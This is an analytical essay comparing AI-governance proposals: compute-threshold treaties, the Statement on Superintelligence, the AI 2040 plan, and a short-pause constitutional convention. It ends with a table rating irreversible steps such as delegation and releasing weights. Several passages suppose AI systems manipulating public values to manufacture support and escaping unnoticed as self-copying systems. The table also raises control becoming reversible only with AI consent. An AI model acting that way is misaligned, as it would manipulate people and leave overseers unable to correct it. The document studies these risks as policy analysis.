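Most proposals for AI set a ceiling. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$. Training some of the models just behind the leading ones in 2025 had taken four or five times the upper limit. Inspectors would also monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

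Better algorithms would undermine these numbers. According to Scher and colleagues, the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of about 3 each year. At that rate, a developer could match a run at the upper limit with an unmonitored run at the lower one after

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

They would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, though they call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. The limits might end once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence.

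The treaty would leave existing models in use, so governments could keep delegating decisions to them, staff could keep losing skills, and chatbots could keep changing what people value. A company could build a million companions with lasting memories on a permitted model. The treaty would keep new self-replicating systems weak, but it would not recall weights already public. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, so these gaps are not failures by their own standard. But they warn that controls on training will not be enough once AI can substantially automate its own development, as Claude has begun to do at Anthropic.

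The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 with the support of Hinton and Bengio, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It sets no numerical limit, so inspectors would have to judge from an unfinished system whether its developer was building superintelligence. Like the draft treaty, it does not rule out any of the five candidate steps for weaker systems. AI systems could also produce the required public support by changing what people want.

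AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a much more detailed plan, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains its triggers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Both countries raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as able as the best human experts. They give AI the "sovereignty layer" of government, including control of nuclear weapons, once they are "very certain that AIs are fully aligned". Humans still decide ordinary policy.

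*A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan for an agreement between America and China, with reversibility as one of its four principles. If the agreement breaks down, the new computing power is destroyed, so that neither country can race faster than it could have before. China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces could easily reach them.

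Destroying the computing power built since 2029 would restore the earlier balance but very little else. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo. If computing power had doubled every year since 2029, over 99% of it would be new by 2036, and destroying it would stop most of the economy when few people could take back the work from AI. It might also wrong the AI workers running on it, if they had claims. Each country would therefore have a strong reason not to carry out the threat, which makes the threat less believable.

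Kokotajlo also expects new ideologies, many of them discovered by AIs, to replace old ones in these years. The plan would require companies to publish how they train their models, which could expose deliberate attempts to influence people but would not stop values from drifting. The plan does address one candidate step directly, by advising developers not to publish the weights of the most capable models.

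Some critics think the plan's ceiling is in the wrong place. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, and wanted limits on what they may share. Kokotajlo replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, would rather shut down development, because he expects humans and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. AI Futures Project takes a shutdown seriously but doubts it would last, since the START arms-control treaties collapsed after about thirty years. If it is right about treaties, a moratorium could not protect a long reflection for even a century.

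MacAskill has suggested starting with something much smaller. Once human-level aligned AI exists, the leading country would invite representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution for the new world, including what rights AIs should have. They could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate it. He would also start a pause in AI development at one month, which the leading country might be able to manage alone, and extend it if people needed longer.

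A short pause is easier to agree on than a long one, but it continues only if every renewal passes. If each monthly renewal has a 99% chance of passing, the pause has about a 30% chance of lasting ten years. Development resumes when a pause lapses, whereas an AI system has to stop when its permit expires. The convention would also come late, because by the time anyone has built human-level AI, the weights of weaker systems may be everywhere, some professions may have stopped training people, and the delegates may be relying on AI for advice about the constitution.

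A drafter could use several triggers at once. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) would require reports at regular intervals, whenever computing power passes a threshold, and whenever somebody detects a worrying capability. Only the regular reports would be likely to reveal a slow loss, because they don't depend on a particular event. They would have to cover the customers who depend on AI as well as the project that builds it.

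### Rating the five candidates

The best kind of line depends on the step. A list of prohibited steps suits definite acts, such as releasing a self-copying system, publishing a model's weights or giving AI systems the vote, because a ban can apply before anyone does them.

Delegation and loss of skill are better suited to reversal tests and expiring permits. Contracts have dates, but dependence grows between those dates, and Kokotajlo describes both trust-handoff and decision-handoff as matters of degree. The institutions needed to reverse a handoff also have to survive. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that people should not dismantle their own decision-making institutions during a handoff, because the chance that AIs will return decisions to humans is high enough to justify keeping them.

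None of the four approaches works well for changes in values. A legislature can forbid secret instructions to influence users, but it cannot test whether a change in public values is reversible by asking people to return to their old values for a week. The table rates each candidate step assuming that a moratorium begins before the step is complete.

| Candidate step | Is it a datable act? | Can people observe it? | Can people rehearse undoing it? | Who could undo it? |
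|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating decisions to AI | Partly: contracts and laws have dates, but dependence does not | Partly, through reports and audits | Yes, while people can still overrule the system | A firm or legislature, or rivals acting together; after a trust-handoff, perhaps only with the AI systems' consent |
| Releasing self-copying systems or model weights | Yes, though an escape may go unnoticed | Yes for publication; only partly for later copies | Only on a closed network | Perhaps defenders acting together; nobody could recall every copy of published weights |
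| Losing skills and infrastructure | Rarely: people may recognise the last intake of trainees only years later | Yes, if staff take tests without AI | Yes, by working without AI | Remaining experts, or allies who kept the skill |
| Changing what people value | Rarely | Partly: surveys can detect a change but not whether it is an improvement | No | The people whose values changed, if they still wanted to |
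| Creating AI systems with claims | Usually: a launch or a law | Yes for the launch; not for whether the systems have interests | Partly, by suspending and restarting them | The developer or a legislature at first; later perhaps only with the agreement of courts or AI voters |
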